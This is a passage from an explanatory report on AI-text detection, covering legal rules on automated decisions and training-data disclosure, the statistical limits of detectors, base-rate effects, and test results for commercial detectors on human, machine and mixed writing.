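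Data protection authorities rejected that idea in guidelines they first adopted in 2017. For the human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

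The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency, the only party able to explain the score, would not count as having made a decision.

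On this view, a lender's signature does not prove that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case, so the outcome was practically fixed before any employee saw the application. The manager who approved four suspensions without reading the plan was in much the same position as those employees.

The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and it is hard to see how it could have. A loan officer who agrees with the score 98 times out of 100 might be accepting it without checking, or might be studying every file and finding that the score is usually right. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the officer looked at, how long the review took and what happened in the two cases where the officer disagreed. An approval log with only a name and a time would not be enough.

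### What developers must say about synthetic data

Rules on training data rely on developers to say which data is machine-made, but developers often do not know. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The template's section on synthetic data covers AI-generated data that the developer created, or had others create on its behalf, to train the model. This includes distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The developer must also identify the models that produced the data, at least those on the market.

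Text that the developer collected from the web goes in a different section of the summary, regardless of who or what wrote it. A model could learn from a great deal of machine text without the summary listing any of it as synthetic. Similarly, a developer that pays for human ratings and unknowingly receives a chatbot's has no reason to list them as AI-generated, so even an honestly completed summary would be wrong.

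California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. Among other things, they must state whether they used "synthetic data generation" in development. The law defines this as a process that uses seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. The definition fits a hospital that turns real patient records into invented ones with a similar mix of ages and illnesses. It is a poorer fit for a chatbot answering an open question, where it is unclear what the seed would be. (One could argue that the chatbot's own training data is the seed, but then almost everything a model produces would qualify.)

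The two laws could thus lead a developer to classify the same data differently. If a developer has a chatbot write 10,000 answers to train a new model, those answers clearly belong in the synthetic section of the EU summary, but whether they count as synthetic in California depends on how broadly one reads "seed data". Neither law requires the developer to estimate how much of its scraped text was written by machines, so both summaries are better evidence of what the developer set out to do than of what its data contains.

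### China's labels for uncertain cases

China's labelling measures allow for that kind of uncertainty. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that generate content must add visible labels in many cases, along with hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must then check what users upload and choose one of three public notices.

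If the metadata identifies an item as AI-generated, the platform tells the public that it is. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the item, the platform tells the public that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it describes the item as suspected AI content.

These categories reflect the strength of the evidence that AI was used, not how much of the item it produced. A photograph with one AI-generated detail and a wholly synthetic video could both receive the firmest notice if their metadata is intact. Platforms therefore don't have to judge how much AI is too much, which the EU's drafters struggled to do. However, the notice doesn't tell viewers what the AI did.

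The order of the categories is also a little odd. A file gets a weaker notice when the user admits to using AI than when its metadata contains an AI label, although people rarely have much to gain from a false admission and metadata can be forged. The measures prohibit forging or removing labels, but this may not deter the people most inclined to do either. The order makes more sense if the aim is to rank evidence by how easily a platform can check it.

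There is no notice for content that a person made, and an item without a notice may still be machine content that left no trace the platform recognised. The "suspected" notice can also be applied to human work. If a platform relies on a detector and people upload little AI content, most "suspected" notices could be wrong, as most flags were in Schnell's example of the 10,000 essays.

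## Theory: what can be inferred from a finished text

When a text comes with no mark, record or declaration of its origin, a detector can judge it only by its content. The overlap between human and machine writing then limits how accurate any detector can be.

### The smallest possible error

Schnell derives the limit by imagining two lotteries, one that draws a text at random from everything people might write in some setting and one that draws from everything a machine might write. P_H(x) is the chance that the human lottery produces a particular text x, and P_A(x) is the chance that the machine lottery does. An observer sees one text and must say which lottery it came from. To make this as easy as possible, the derivation assumes that the observer knows both sets of chances exactly, that the two lotteries are equally likely, and that every text comes wholly from one of them.

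Suppose a rater has to explain a choice with one of four stock comments:

| Comment | Human | Machine | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's clearer" | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| "It answers the question" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| "It's more accurate and comprehensive" | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| "Just seemed better" | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The observer's best strategy is to name whichever source produces the comment more often. This guess is wrong when the less likely source wrote the comment, so the errors come from the smaller number in each row. Those numbers add up to 50%, the overlap between the two sources. Each source writes half of the comments, so the average error is half the overlap, or 25%.

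Statisticians measure how far apart two distributions are by their total variation, or TV:

TV(P_H, P_A) = ½ × the sum of |P_H(x) − P_A(x)| over all texts x

Here the differences are 30, 0, 50 and 20 percentage points, which gives a TV of 0.5. A TV of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and a TV of 1 means that they have no text in common. The overlap is always 1 − TV, so:

smallest possible average error = ½[1 − TV(P_H, P_A)]

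The second comment is equally likely to come from either source, so the observer can label it either way. Labelling it human gives a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 40%. Labelling it machine swaps the two rates, and their average stays at 25%. A better program couldn't lower that average, because the comment doesn't contain the information needed to identify its source.

Only the last comment can be labelled with certainty, because the machine never writes it and so a person must have. To be certain that a machine wrote a text, the observer would need to know that no person could have written it. Schnell calls that an "audacious claim" to make about ordinary prose.

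When texts mix human and machine writing, the limit on detection depends on the labelling rule. If the rule counts a lightly corrected human essay as AI, many texts labelled as AI will be nearly human, which lowers the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI distributions. A detector that does well under one rule might therefore have no chance of doing well under another.

### As machines write more like people

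Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used total variation to argue that detection will get harder. They start from the fact that no detector's detection rate (the share of machine text it catches) can exceed its false positive rate by more than the total variation between human and machine text. Catching 90% of machine text with 1% false positives requires a total variation of at least 0.89, which means that human and machine text can hardly overlap.

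Their main result concerns the AUROC, a standard score for detectors. It is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2 the ceiling is 0.68, and at 0.1 it is just under 0.6. (Detectors can't always reach the ceiling. For the four comments it is 0.875, but the best possible detector scores about 0.84.)

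This inequality holds for any two distributions. The pessimistic conclusion also needs the assumption that better models write more like people, and the evidence for that is fairly weak. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language and found that the larger ones came closer to it. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with real web text. There are far too many possible texts to compare directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But this grouping hides differences within each group, so the real distances may have been much larger. GPT-2 was also trained only to predict text, whereas developers further train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, so a more capable chatbot could easily have a more distinctive style.

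### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can work with even a small difference if it has enough text. Suppose the rater leaves two of the stock comments instead of one, drawn independently from the same source. "It's clearer" twice makes up 16% of human pairs but only 1% of machine pairs. Adding up the smaller of the two percentages for each of the 16 possible pairs gives an overlap of 31%, so the smallest possible error drops from 25% to 15.5%. With more comments, the overlap shrinks exponentially towards zero, unless the two distributions are exactly the same.

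If the TV for one sample is δ, their proof shows that a number of samples proportional to 1/δ² is enough. Halving δ can therefore quadruple the text required. By one of their formulas, about 580 independent samples are enough to bring the sum of the false positive and false negative rates down to 11% when δ = 0.1, and about 145 are enough when δ = 0.2. With a single sample at δ = 0.1, the sum is at least 90%.

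Chakraborty and colleagues also gave a simple word-counting classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Doubling the evidence would normally produce a smaller increase, so something else about the set-up may have helped.

The two papers are compatible and rely on the same inequality. Sadasivan and colleagues consider what happens when the distributions of human and machine text move closer together while the amount of text stays the same. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that some difference remains and increase the amount of text. If a new model cuts the difference per sample to a tenth, a detector may need a hundred times as much text. A teacher with one essay would not have that much, but a platform with an account's entire history might.

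They disagree mainly about which situation is more typical. Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind a social media account that has posted many times and may be a bot. Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment, that a person may have had a hand in a bot's posts, and that sentences in one document are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to sentences that depend on each other, though detection then requires more sentences. This answers the last objection, but the teacher still has only one essay to judge.

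Paid data work looks more like the social media case, because a platform may hold hundreds of answers from the same worker. But the result assumes that one source wrote all of them. If a worker uses a chatbot for a third of the tasks, pooling the answers might show that some came from a chatbot without showing which.

Length also affects the error rates of a detector already in use. Many detectors average a score over the words of a text, and these averages vary more for short texts than for long ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculate that a threshold set for 1% false positives gives about 5% on texts half as long and 12% on texts a quarter as long. This assumes that the average human score doesn't change with length. For some detectors it does, and the false positive rate can then fall on shorter texts, along with the share of machine text caught. A false positive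 rate measured on essays is therefore a poor guide to the rate on raters' one-sentence explanations.

### Many human and machine distributions

Human and machine text each come from many distributions, although the argument so far has assumed one of each. As Schnell points out, a mathematician's proof of a lemma and a schoolchild's exam answer come from different distributions, and different models, prompts and later edits produce different machine distributions. A general detector therefore has to separate every plausible human writer from every plausible machine.

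Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this to a university that doesn't know how each student writes. Suppose that 10% of students write so much like a machine that the TV between each student's writing and the machine's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine essays must then flag those students' own work at least 75% of the time. That alone is at least 7.5% of all honest essays, or 750 false accusations if 10,000 students each submit one. If the university instead limits every student's risk of a false accusation to 1%, and the most machine-like student's writing is at a TV of 0.05 from the machine's, the detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

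The same reasoning applies to groups. A group's average false positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the total variation distance between the group's pooled writing and the machine's. So if people writing in a second language write much like a chatbot, any detector that catches most machine text will often flag their writing too.

The argument is sound, but nobody has measured how many students write that much like a machine, and Garland presents the numbers only as an illustration. A TV of 0.05 seems extremely low for a whole essay, because Chakraborty and colleagues' result implies that small habits add up over a thousand words. Garland relies partly on tests in which detectors flagged many non-native writers, but a detector can mistake a person's writing for a machine's when a better detector would not. Schnell describes two studies that suggest this happens. Liang and colleagues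 found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test and reported near-perfect results, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers.

Those results also show why it is risky to apply an error rate to a new population. A detector's false positive rate depends on the mix of human writing it is tested on. When Janga and Zhan set a threshold to flag 5% of human passages overall, it flagged 13% of the short ones from Wikipedia and under 1% of those from news stories. The detection rate likewise depends on the mix of models that produced the machine text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) treats machine text as a mixture of many models' outputs, which is realistic, but the mixture changes whenever people switch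 to a new chatbot. Human writing changes too, and people may pick up habits from the chatbots they read.

### One detector at two base rates

Suppose someone runs a detector on 10,000 texts, and on these texts it catches 90% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones.

| | 40% machine | 2% machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts flagged | 3,600 of 4,000 | 180 of 200 |
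| Human texts flagged | 60 of 6,000 | 98 of 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 65% |
| Machine texts left unflagged | 400 | 20 |
| Machine share of unflagged texts | 6% | 0.2% |

When a developer filters a collection that is 40% machine text, 98% of the flagged texts are machine-made, but so are about 6% of the texts kept as human. Running the same detector again would give the same results. A stricter threshold would remove more of the machine text, but also more of the human text.

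An employer checking workers of whom only 2% used a chatbot has the opposite problem. Hardly any machine text gets through, but about a third of the flagged workers are innocent. The general formula is the one that doctors use for imperfect medical tests, given for example in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

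share of flags that are right = d × b ÷ [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

A low base rate can make a weaker detector useless. If only 2% of the stock comments came from a machine, even "It's more accurate and comprehensive" would come from a person about 89% of the time. The observer would make the fewest errors by calling every comment human, and would be wrong only 2% of the time, but would never identify any of the machine's comments.

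As Schnell notes, a detector's "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled score or an estimate of the share of sentences that look machine-made. Even if it is meant as the probability that the text is machine-made, it depends on the base rate the developer assumed, which may be very different from the one in a particular classroom or workplace.

How much a second flagged text from the same worker adds depends on whether the detector's mistakes on honest workers are independent. Suppose 10,000 workers each submit two texts, and 200 of them use a chatbot for both. The detector flags about 162 of those 200 twice. If its mistakes on honest workers are independent, it flags only one of the other 9,800 twice, so a double flag is right 99% of the time. If the false positives instead all fall on the 1% of honest workers who write like a chatbot, it flags 98 honest workers twice, and a double flag is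 right only 62% of the time, slightly less often than a single flag. The average false positive rate is 1% in both cases, so the employer can't use it to determine which one applies.

Two detectors used on the same text may not make independent mistakes. Visokay, Pan and colleagues found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that two unrelated detectors wrongly flagged the same human web pages about as often as chance would predict, but that detectors tended to miss the same machine texts, especially when both detectors came from the same developer.

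### Correcting an estimated share

The correction for a raw count of flags, mentioned earlier, starts from the fact that some flags fall on machine text and some on human text:

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. In the 2% collection, the detector flags 278 of 10,000 texts, or 2.78%. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 89% gives the true share, 2%. In the 40% collection, it flags 36.6%, and the formula gives 40%.

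The estimate is too high if the true false positive rate on these texts is 5% but the analyst still believes it is 1%. In the 2% collection, the detector then flags 180 machine texts and 490 human ones, or 6.7% of the total. The formula gives (6.7 − 1) ÷ 89, or about 6.4%, more than three times the true share. If the collection contained no machine text, the estimate would still be about 4.5%. At a 40% base rate, the same mistake has a much smaller relative effect, giving an estimate of about 43%.

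By contrast, if the detector catches 60% of machine text instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate is about a third too low at either base rate. False positives are therefore the main concern when measuring a small share.

An error of this size is realistic. Visokay and colleagues set a detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on test data. On web pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. They used these pages to estimate separate false positive rates for different kinds of page.

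Texts written before AI writing was common are probably the best available check on false positives, provided they come from the same source as the new texts. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many scientific papers contain AI text, takes its false positive rate from papers written in 2020–2022. But older texts can't show whether people's own writing has changed since then.

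Missed machine text is harder to measure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checks false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but cannot measure misses among the applicants because no record exists of which ones used AI. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* assumes there are no misses. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate is too low, though not drastically if the detector is good. With the 90% detector and a true share of 40%, the estimate would be about 36%.

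Even an appropriate error rate can be too imprecise to use. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for errors in the test reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV. An analyst who estimates a detector's false positive rate from a few dozen human essays would have the same problem.

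The formula sometimes shows that an error rate must be wrong. If the detector flags 0.5% of a large collection and the analyst assumes a 1% false positive rate, the estimated share is negative. But an estimate of 6.4% looks plausible, so the analyst could not notice that mistake from the arithmetic alone.

### Evidence beyond the text

The limit of ½[1 − TV] applies to whatever evidence the observer has. More evidence can raise the TV and can never make the best possible detector worse, so in a hard case, looking for another kind of evidence often helps more than looking for a better detector.

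One option is to question the author. Schnell compares this with Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with an unseen person or machine and chooses each question based on the previous answers. An instructor can ask a student why they picked an example, or how the argument would change under a new assumption. The formula still applies, but P_H and P_A now describe whole conversations, and the instructor can choose questions that make the two more different. A good answer mainly shows that the student understands the essay, which is often what the instructor cares about, but a student could understand an essay that a chatbot wrote. Nerves or poor spoken English could also make an honest student do badly.

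Earlier writing by the same person also helps. Garland notes that a profile built from several submissions gives partial knowledge of the distribution of that student's writing, so the detector no longer has to allow for every possible student. This only works if the student wrote those submissions unaided.

A watermark changes the machine's distribution by using a secret key to determine which words the generator favours. The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text can then be high for whoever holds the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised a related point in objecting to Sadasivan and colleagues' argument. Language models choose words using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out that once the seed is fixed, the model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. A person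 is very unlikely to write one of them, so the TV is actually close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no practical detector can exploit this without knowing the seed, and that anyone trying to avoid detection can change it. That seems right for ordinary detectors, but a watermark's key gives the detector a secret comparable to the seed.

A log adds evidence without changing the text. Suppose the form with the four stock comments also records whether the rater pasted the comment in, and that raters paste 80% of chatbot comments and 5% of human ones, with the same rates for each of the four comments. The smallest possible error then falls from 25% to just under 11%, but it returns to 25% if raters who use chatbots start retyping the comments and paste only 5% of them.

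## Controlled tests of detectors on human, machine and mixed writing

The theory sets limits on detection but does not show how well real detectors perform. To measure that, researchers run controlled tests in which they give detectors texts whose origins they know and count the mistakes. The same commercial detector can look nearly perfect in one test and nearly useless in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whose writing the researchers used, which model wrote the machine text and what they counted as AI.

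### Non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers taking an English exam and found a false positive rate of 61%. The rate was far lower for essays by American schoolchildren.

The likely cause was perplexity, which many detectors of the time relied on. It measures how unlikely each word is, according to a language model, given the words before it. Models tend to produce likely words, so their text has low perplexity. People writing in a second language often have a smaller vocabulary and stick to phrases they know, which lowers perplexity too. A detector that treats predictable wording as a sign of a machine will therefore flag much of their writing as machine-written.

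Jiang and colleagues' detectors, which showed no such bias in 2024, had learned from essays for a single graduate admissions test, so they had examples of how its non-native candidates write. They also had only one kind of text to deal with, whereas Liang and colleagues tested general detectors on writers the developers may never have considered. (People applying to graduate school in English probably also write it more fluently than the average language student.)

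Neither result shows how often a current commercial detector would wrongly flag two sentences in which a rater explains a choice in their second language. *Evaluating the Accuracy and Reliability of AI Content Detectors in Academic Contexts* describes a newer test of Turnitin, which many universities use, and Originality.ai on 192 texts. These included essays by students learning English as a foreign language, professional writing, AI text and hybrids. Academic Jobs reports that, in what appears to be the same test, Originality.ai was 69% accurate overall and Turnitin 61%, and that both did badly on hybrids.

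Those percentages can't show whether the detectors treated the language students unfairly, because overall accuracy combines false accusations with missed machine text. Mistakes on hybrids also lower the score. If the four kinds of text were equally common, a detector that got every hybrid wrong and nothing else would score 75%.

The subject of a text may also affect detectors' accuracy. Academic Jobs reports 58% accuracy on scientific texts and 96% in the humanities. *Trusting AI to Detect AI* also found significant bias affecting science and engineering subjects, which it attributes to technical writing being formulaic. Like a language student, though for a different reason, a chemist describing a standard procedure has few ways to phrase it.

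### Text by one author, human or machine

The easiest task for a detector is to distinguish text that a person wrote alone from text that a model wrote from a simple prompt. Good commercial detectors now do this very well. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, an older language model, on texts including reviews, blog posts, news, novels and CVs. All three commercial detectors wrongly flagged about 2% or less of the human texts, according to the magazine of Chicago Booth, the business school. The open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78%, according to BFI's 2025 research brief of the same title as the paper.

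With a gap that large, it makes little sense to give one error rate for all "AI detectors". Text length also mattered. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* notes that Originality.ai and GPTZero worked well on longer texts but struggled with very short ones, while Pangram's error rates generally stayed below 1% even on very short texts.

More recent tests have found broadly similar results. Rajendhran and colleagues compared detectors on 19 sets of texts that were wholly human or wholly AI. Pangram 4, the newest version they tested, caught 97.3% of the AI texts on average and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the human ones. In the 2025 PAN competition, models had to imitate the style of particular human writers, which should have made detection harder. The winning system still missed only 1.8% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human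 ones, according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025). The runner-up missed 10.7% of machine texts. Binoculars, a well-known open method that the organisers ran for comparison, wrongly flagged 26% of human texts.

PAN's systems did worse on unfamiliar human writing. On average, they wrongly labelled about 15% of 22 texts from a partner competition as machine-written. Bevendorff and colleagues single out an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models as troublesome. They think the best explanation for the errors is that the topics differed from those in the training data.

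In 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on human writing, AI text from a prompt a few words long, and AI text imitating a specific author. The detectors caught nearly all the plain AI text but missed up to a fifth of the imitations, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. For scientific writing, they missed between 24% and 29% of them.

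The model that wrote the text can matter even more. A study published in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* in June 2026 tested four detectors on 160 papers, 40 of each of four kinds. The human papers were graduate theses written before ChatGPT's release. GPT-4o's Deep Research mode wrote the fully AI papers, and the mixed papers combined human sections with sections by ordinary GPT-4o. The last 40 were the mixed papers after a model had reworded their AI sections to resemble student writing. The table shows the average share of each paper that the detectors attributed to AI.

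| Kind of paper | True AI share | Turnitin | GPTZero | Copyleaks | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed | 46.3% | 33.9% | 21.9% | 23.2% | 45.5% |
| Mixed, AI parts reworded | 44.8% | 35.3% | 21.2% | 23.4% | 43.6% |
| Fully AI | 100% | 0% | 14.3% | 14.0% | 85.7% |

Three of the four detectors reported less AI in papers written entirely by a machine than in papers half written by one. The researchers suggest this was because Deep Research was the most advanced system available at the time. Turnitin effectively cleared all 40 fully AI papers. Its average of zero leaves out 19 of them, because it gives an asterisk instead of a number for scores above zero but below 20%. No fully AI paper scored above 27% with GPTZero or 39% with Copyleaks. A teacher relying on any of these three detectors would have had little reason to suspect the fully AI papers.

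The detectors did much better on false positives. Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram gave no human thesis a score above zero, apart from three that Turnitin marked as uncertain. GPTZero's highest score for a human thesis was 5%. But 40 theses are too few to show that the false positive rate is very low. A detector that wrongly flags 7% of such theses would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 40. Long theses by graduate students are also a fairly easy case for detectors.

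Rewording made little difference in this study, but deliberate rewriting generally lowers detection rates. *Trusting AI to Detect AI* reports that up to 88% of AI content can go undetected after editing.

### When people and models write together

Researchers usually make mixed texts by joining human and AI passages or by having a model revise a finished human text. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) covers a study by Lucky Atamhenwan, who ran 81 essays with varying amounts of AI text through Turnitin. The results suggest that detectors may overstate minor AI use and understate heavier use. Turnitin also underestimated the AI share of the mixed papers in the June 2026 study. If this pattern is general, a detector's percentage is a poor way to distinguish students who used AI a little from those who used it a lot.

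Dycke and colleagues built a more natural test by recording people as they wrote with a model. In sessions of roughly 90 minutes, participants each wrote four texts of about 350 to 450 words. They wrote one alone. For the other three, they could ask a model to continue the text or revise a selected passage, then accept or reject the result. The editor logged every edit and prompt. After filtering, 362 texts by 99 people remained, including 95 written alone.

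The main score in this test is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are AI, and recall is the share of AI texts that the detector flags (called the detection rate in the previous section).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, but a useless one can also score high when most of the texts are AI. Dycke and colleagues counted a text as AI if at least half its words were AI, and by that rule a program that labels every text "AI" scores 0.743. Its recall is 1 because it misses no AI texts, and its precision is the share of texts that count as AI. A score of 0.743 means this share was 59%, or 214 of the 362 texts.

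Six of the eight open detectors had an F1 score of exactly 0.743, because they flagged nearly every text as AI. At PAN, one entry flagged every human text as AI and still finished ahead of three other teams, with an average score of 0.87. An F1 score therefore means little without the false positive rate and the score a detector would get by always answering "AI".

Pangram scored 0.932 on whole texts and GPTZero 0.908, both far better than a program that flags everything. The published scores imply that Pangram caught about 207 of the 214 AI texts and GPTZero about 192. Of the 148 texts that counted as human, Pangram wrongly flagged 23 (15.5%) and GPTZero 17 (11.5%).

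These false positive rates are dozens of times higher than the 0.3% that Rajendhran and colleagues found for Pangram 4, probably partly because of how the test treated mixed texts. Pangram and GPTZero can both label a text as mixed, but Dycke and colleagues needed a yes-or-no answer, so they converted every verdict other than "human" to "AI". The 148 texts that counted as human included about 53 in which AI had written some of the text, but less than half. If a detector correctly labelled one of these as mixed, that counted as a false positive. These 53 texts could account for all of the false positives, though the published scores don't show whether they did.

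When a detector called a wholly AI passage "Mixed", Epoch AI counted it as a miss, whereas Dycke and colleagues would have counted it as a success. Both choices are defensible, but the difference makes it unsafe to compare the two tests' error rates.

Changing the definition of AI text had a much larger effect. Dycke and colleagues scored the same detectors under several of the definitions described earlier:

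| What counts as AI | GPTZero F1 | GPTZero false positives | Pangram F1 | Pangram false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with at least half AI words | 0.908 | 11.5% | 0.932 | 15.5% |
| Sentences with at least half AI words | 0.869 | 18.1% | 0.850 | 33.5% |
| Phrases not found in the human texts | 0.726 | 37.1% | 0.743 | 41.9% |
| AI sentences that answer the prompt or hold a key idea | 0.448 | 50.0% | 0.436 | 56.1% |
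| AI sentences from anything beyond polishing | 0.255 | 54.3% | 0.250 | 60.1% |

The last row matches a common policy under which students may use AI only to polish their language. Pangram wrongly flagged 60% of the sentences that this policy permits. It still flagged sentences with machine wording, but many of them were now permitted because the writer had only asked for polishing. The detector has no access to the prompt, so it can't directly tell a polished sentence from one that a model invented.

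A model labelled which sentences broke the policy, so these labels could be wrong. Two of the researchers checked 70 sentences by hand, and the model's labels agreed well with theirs (F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.90).

The commercial and open detectors' scores on this last definition are probably not comparable, so it would be unwise to rank one group against the other. ADAL, an open detector, scored 0.567 while flagging 99.9% of permitted sentences, which is possible only if at least 40% of all the sentences broke the policy. With that many violations, Pangram's score would mean that it caught at most 27% of them while flagging 60% of the permitted sentences, which is hard to believe for a detector that otherwise does so well on AI wording. The commercial detectors' high false positive rates are easier to trust, because such rates are expected from programs that analyse only wording.

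Other tests support that explanation. *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts* (2025) introduced a collection of essays with several levels of student contribution, from fully human to fully AI. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on these essays, and it flagged 54.6% of the human essays to which a model had made only minor corrections and 94.3% of those a model had rewritten while keeping their content. A school that bans all AI could reasonably call these detections correct, but one that allows grammar correction would be wrongly accusing more than half of the students who used a model only for that.

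Even with the definition fixed, results on one collection may not carry over to another. Dycke and colleagues ran the open detectors on six collections, always counting a text as AI if AI wrote at least half its words. Log Rank scores text by how highly a language model ranks each word among the possible next words. It had the best AUROC on their own texts, at 0.825, but scored 0.477 on Mixset, slightly worse than guessing. They left Pangram and GPTZero out of this comparison because running them on everything would have cost over $1,500.

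When Dycke and colleagues varied the threshold between 10% and 50% AI words, one detector's F1 changed by at least 0.07 on every collection and by up to 0.8 on one.

### Identifying how a text came about

A detector that recognised the type of collaboration could avoid some of these problems. PAN's 2025 competition tested systems on this, using its six classes. The best system classified 74% of texts correctly, compared with 57% for the organisers' baseline. Labelling every text "human-written, then machine-polished", the largest class, would have been right for 31%.

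The winner's F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the baseline. PAN calculated F1 separately for each class and then averaged the results, so a rare class counted as much as a common one.

*Unibuc* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025) describes one of the weaker entries and gives some idea of why the task is hard. The system scored 0.43 on the final test and 0.59 on the practice data. The practice score rose to 0.84 when texts from one collection, which had not appeared in training, were excluded. The system had misclassified 97% of the machine-continued texts in that collection, often as machine-polished. It had apparently learned the features of particular models and datasets more than the difference between polishing and continuing.

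That mistake matters because many universities would allow a student to have a model polish a finished essay, but not to write an opening and have the model do the rest. The PAN winner generalised better but still got about a quarter of the texts wrong, so its output would be weak evidence against an individual.

### Detecting who supplied the ideas

In 2026 two groups tried to detect the source of a text's ideas rather than of its wording. IdeaLens, the detector by Rajendhran and colleagues, first uses a language model to reduce a text to an outline. Each item gives a passage's role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. A classifier then estimates whether the outlined ideas came from a person or an AI.

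To train the classifier on their million Pangram-labelled documents, they assumed that whoever wrote the words also came up with the ideas. They paraphrased the outlines to remove traces of the original wording. For comparison, they trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels.

IdeaLens flagged 95% of the texts that models wrote from a topic alone, but about 7% of those they wrote from a full human outline. Longer prompts alone don't explain the drop, because IdeaLens also flagged over 96% of the texts written from AI-made plans, however detailed the plan.

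The opposite case is harder to test, because researchers need people who will take ideas from an AI and write every word themselves. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 computer science students and staff write 50 stories in person from outlines of AI stories. IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 (68%), while ProseLens flagged none. This is good evidence that IdeaLens responds to something other than wording, though it missed about a third of the stories.

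Pangram 4 flagged four of the 50 stories. These are false positives, because Pangram is meant to identify who wrote the words, and people wrote all 50. The false positive rate was 8%, compared with 0.3% in the main comparison. Fifty stories are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that content can affect a wording detector too.

A more basic worry is that IdeaLens may detect how generic an idea is rather than where it came from. It tends to score ideas as AI when they cite numbers without the context needed to check them or claim more than their evidence supports, and as human when they discuss downsides or name sources that a reader could look up. But many people argue vaguely and overstate their case, and a model with web access can cite specific sources. IdeaLens rated the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed as 98.3% likely to be AI, above its threshold of 86.3%. Rajendhran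 and colleagues rightly caution that this is a prediction and not direct evidence of how the piece was written.

Zou and colleagues studied peer reviews, where the source of an idea matters because reviewers are supposed to supply expert judgement. Their detector, InsightShield, takes a sentence from a review, along with the surrounding sentences and the paper under review, and classifies the point as coming from a person, an AI or both. On reviews involving GPT-4o, it reached an F1 of 0.94.

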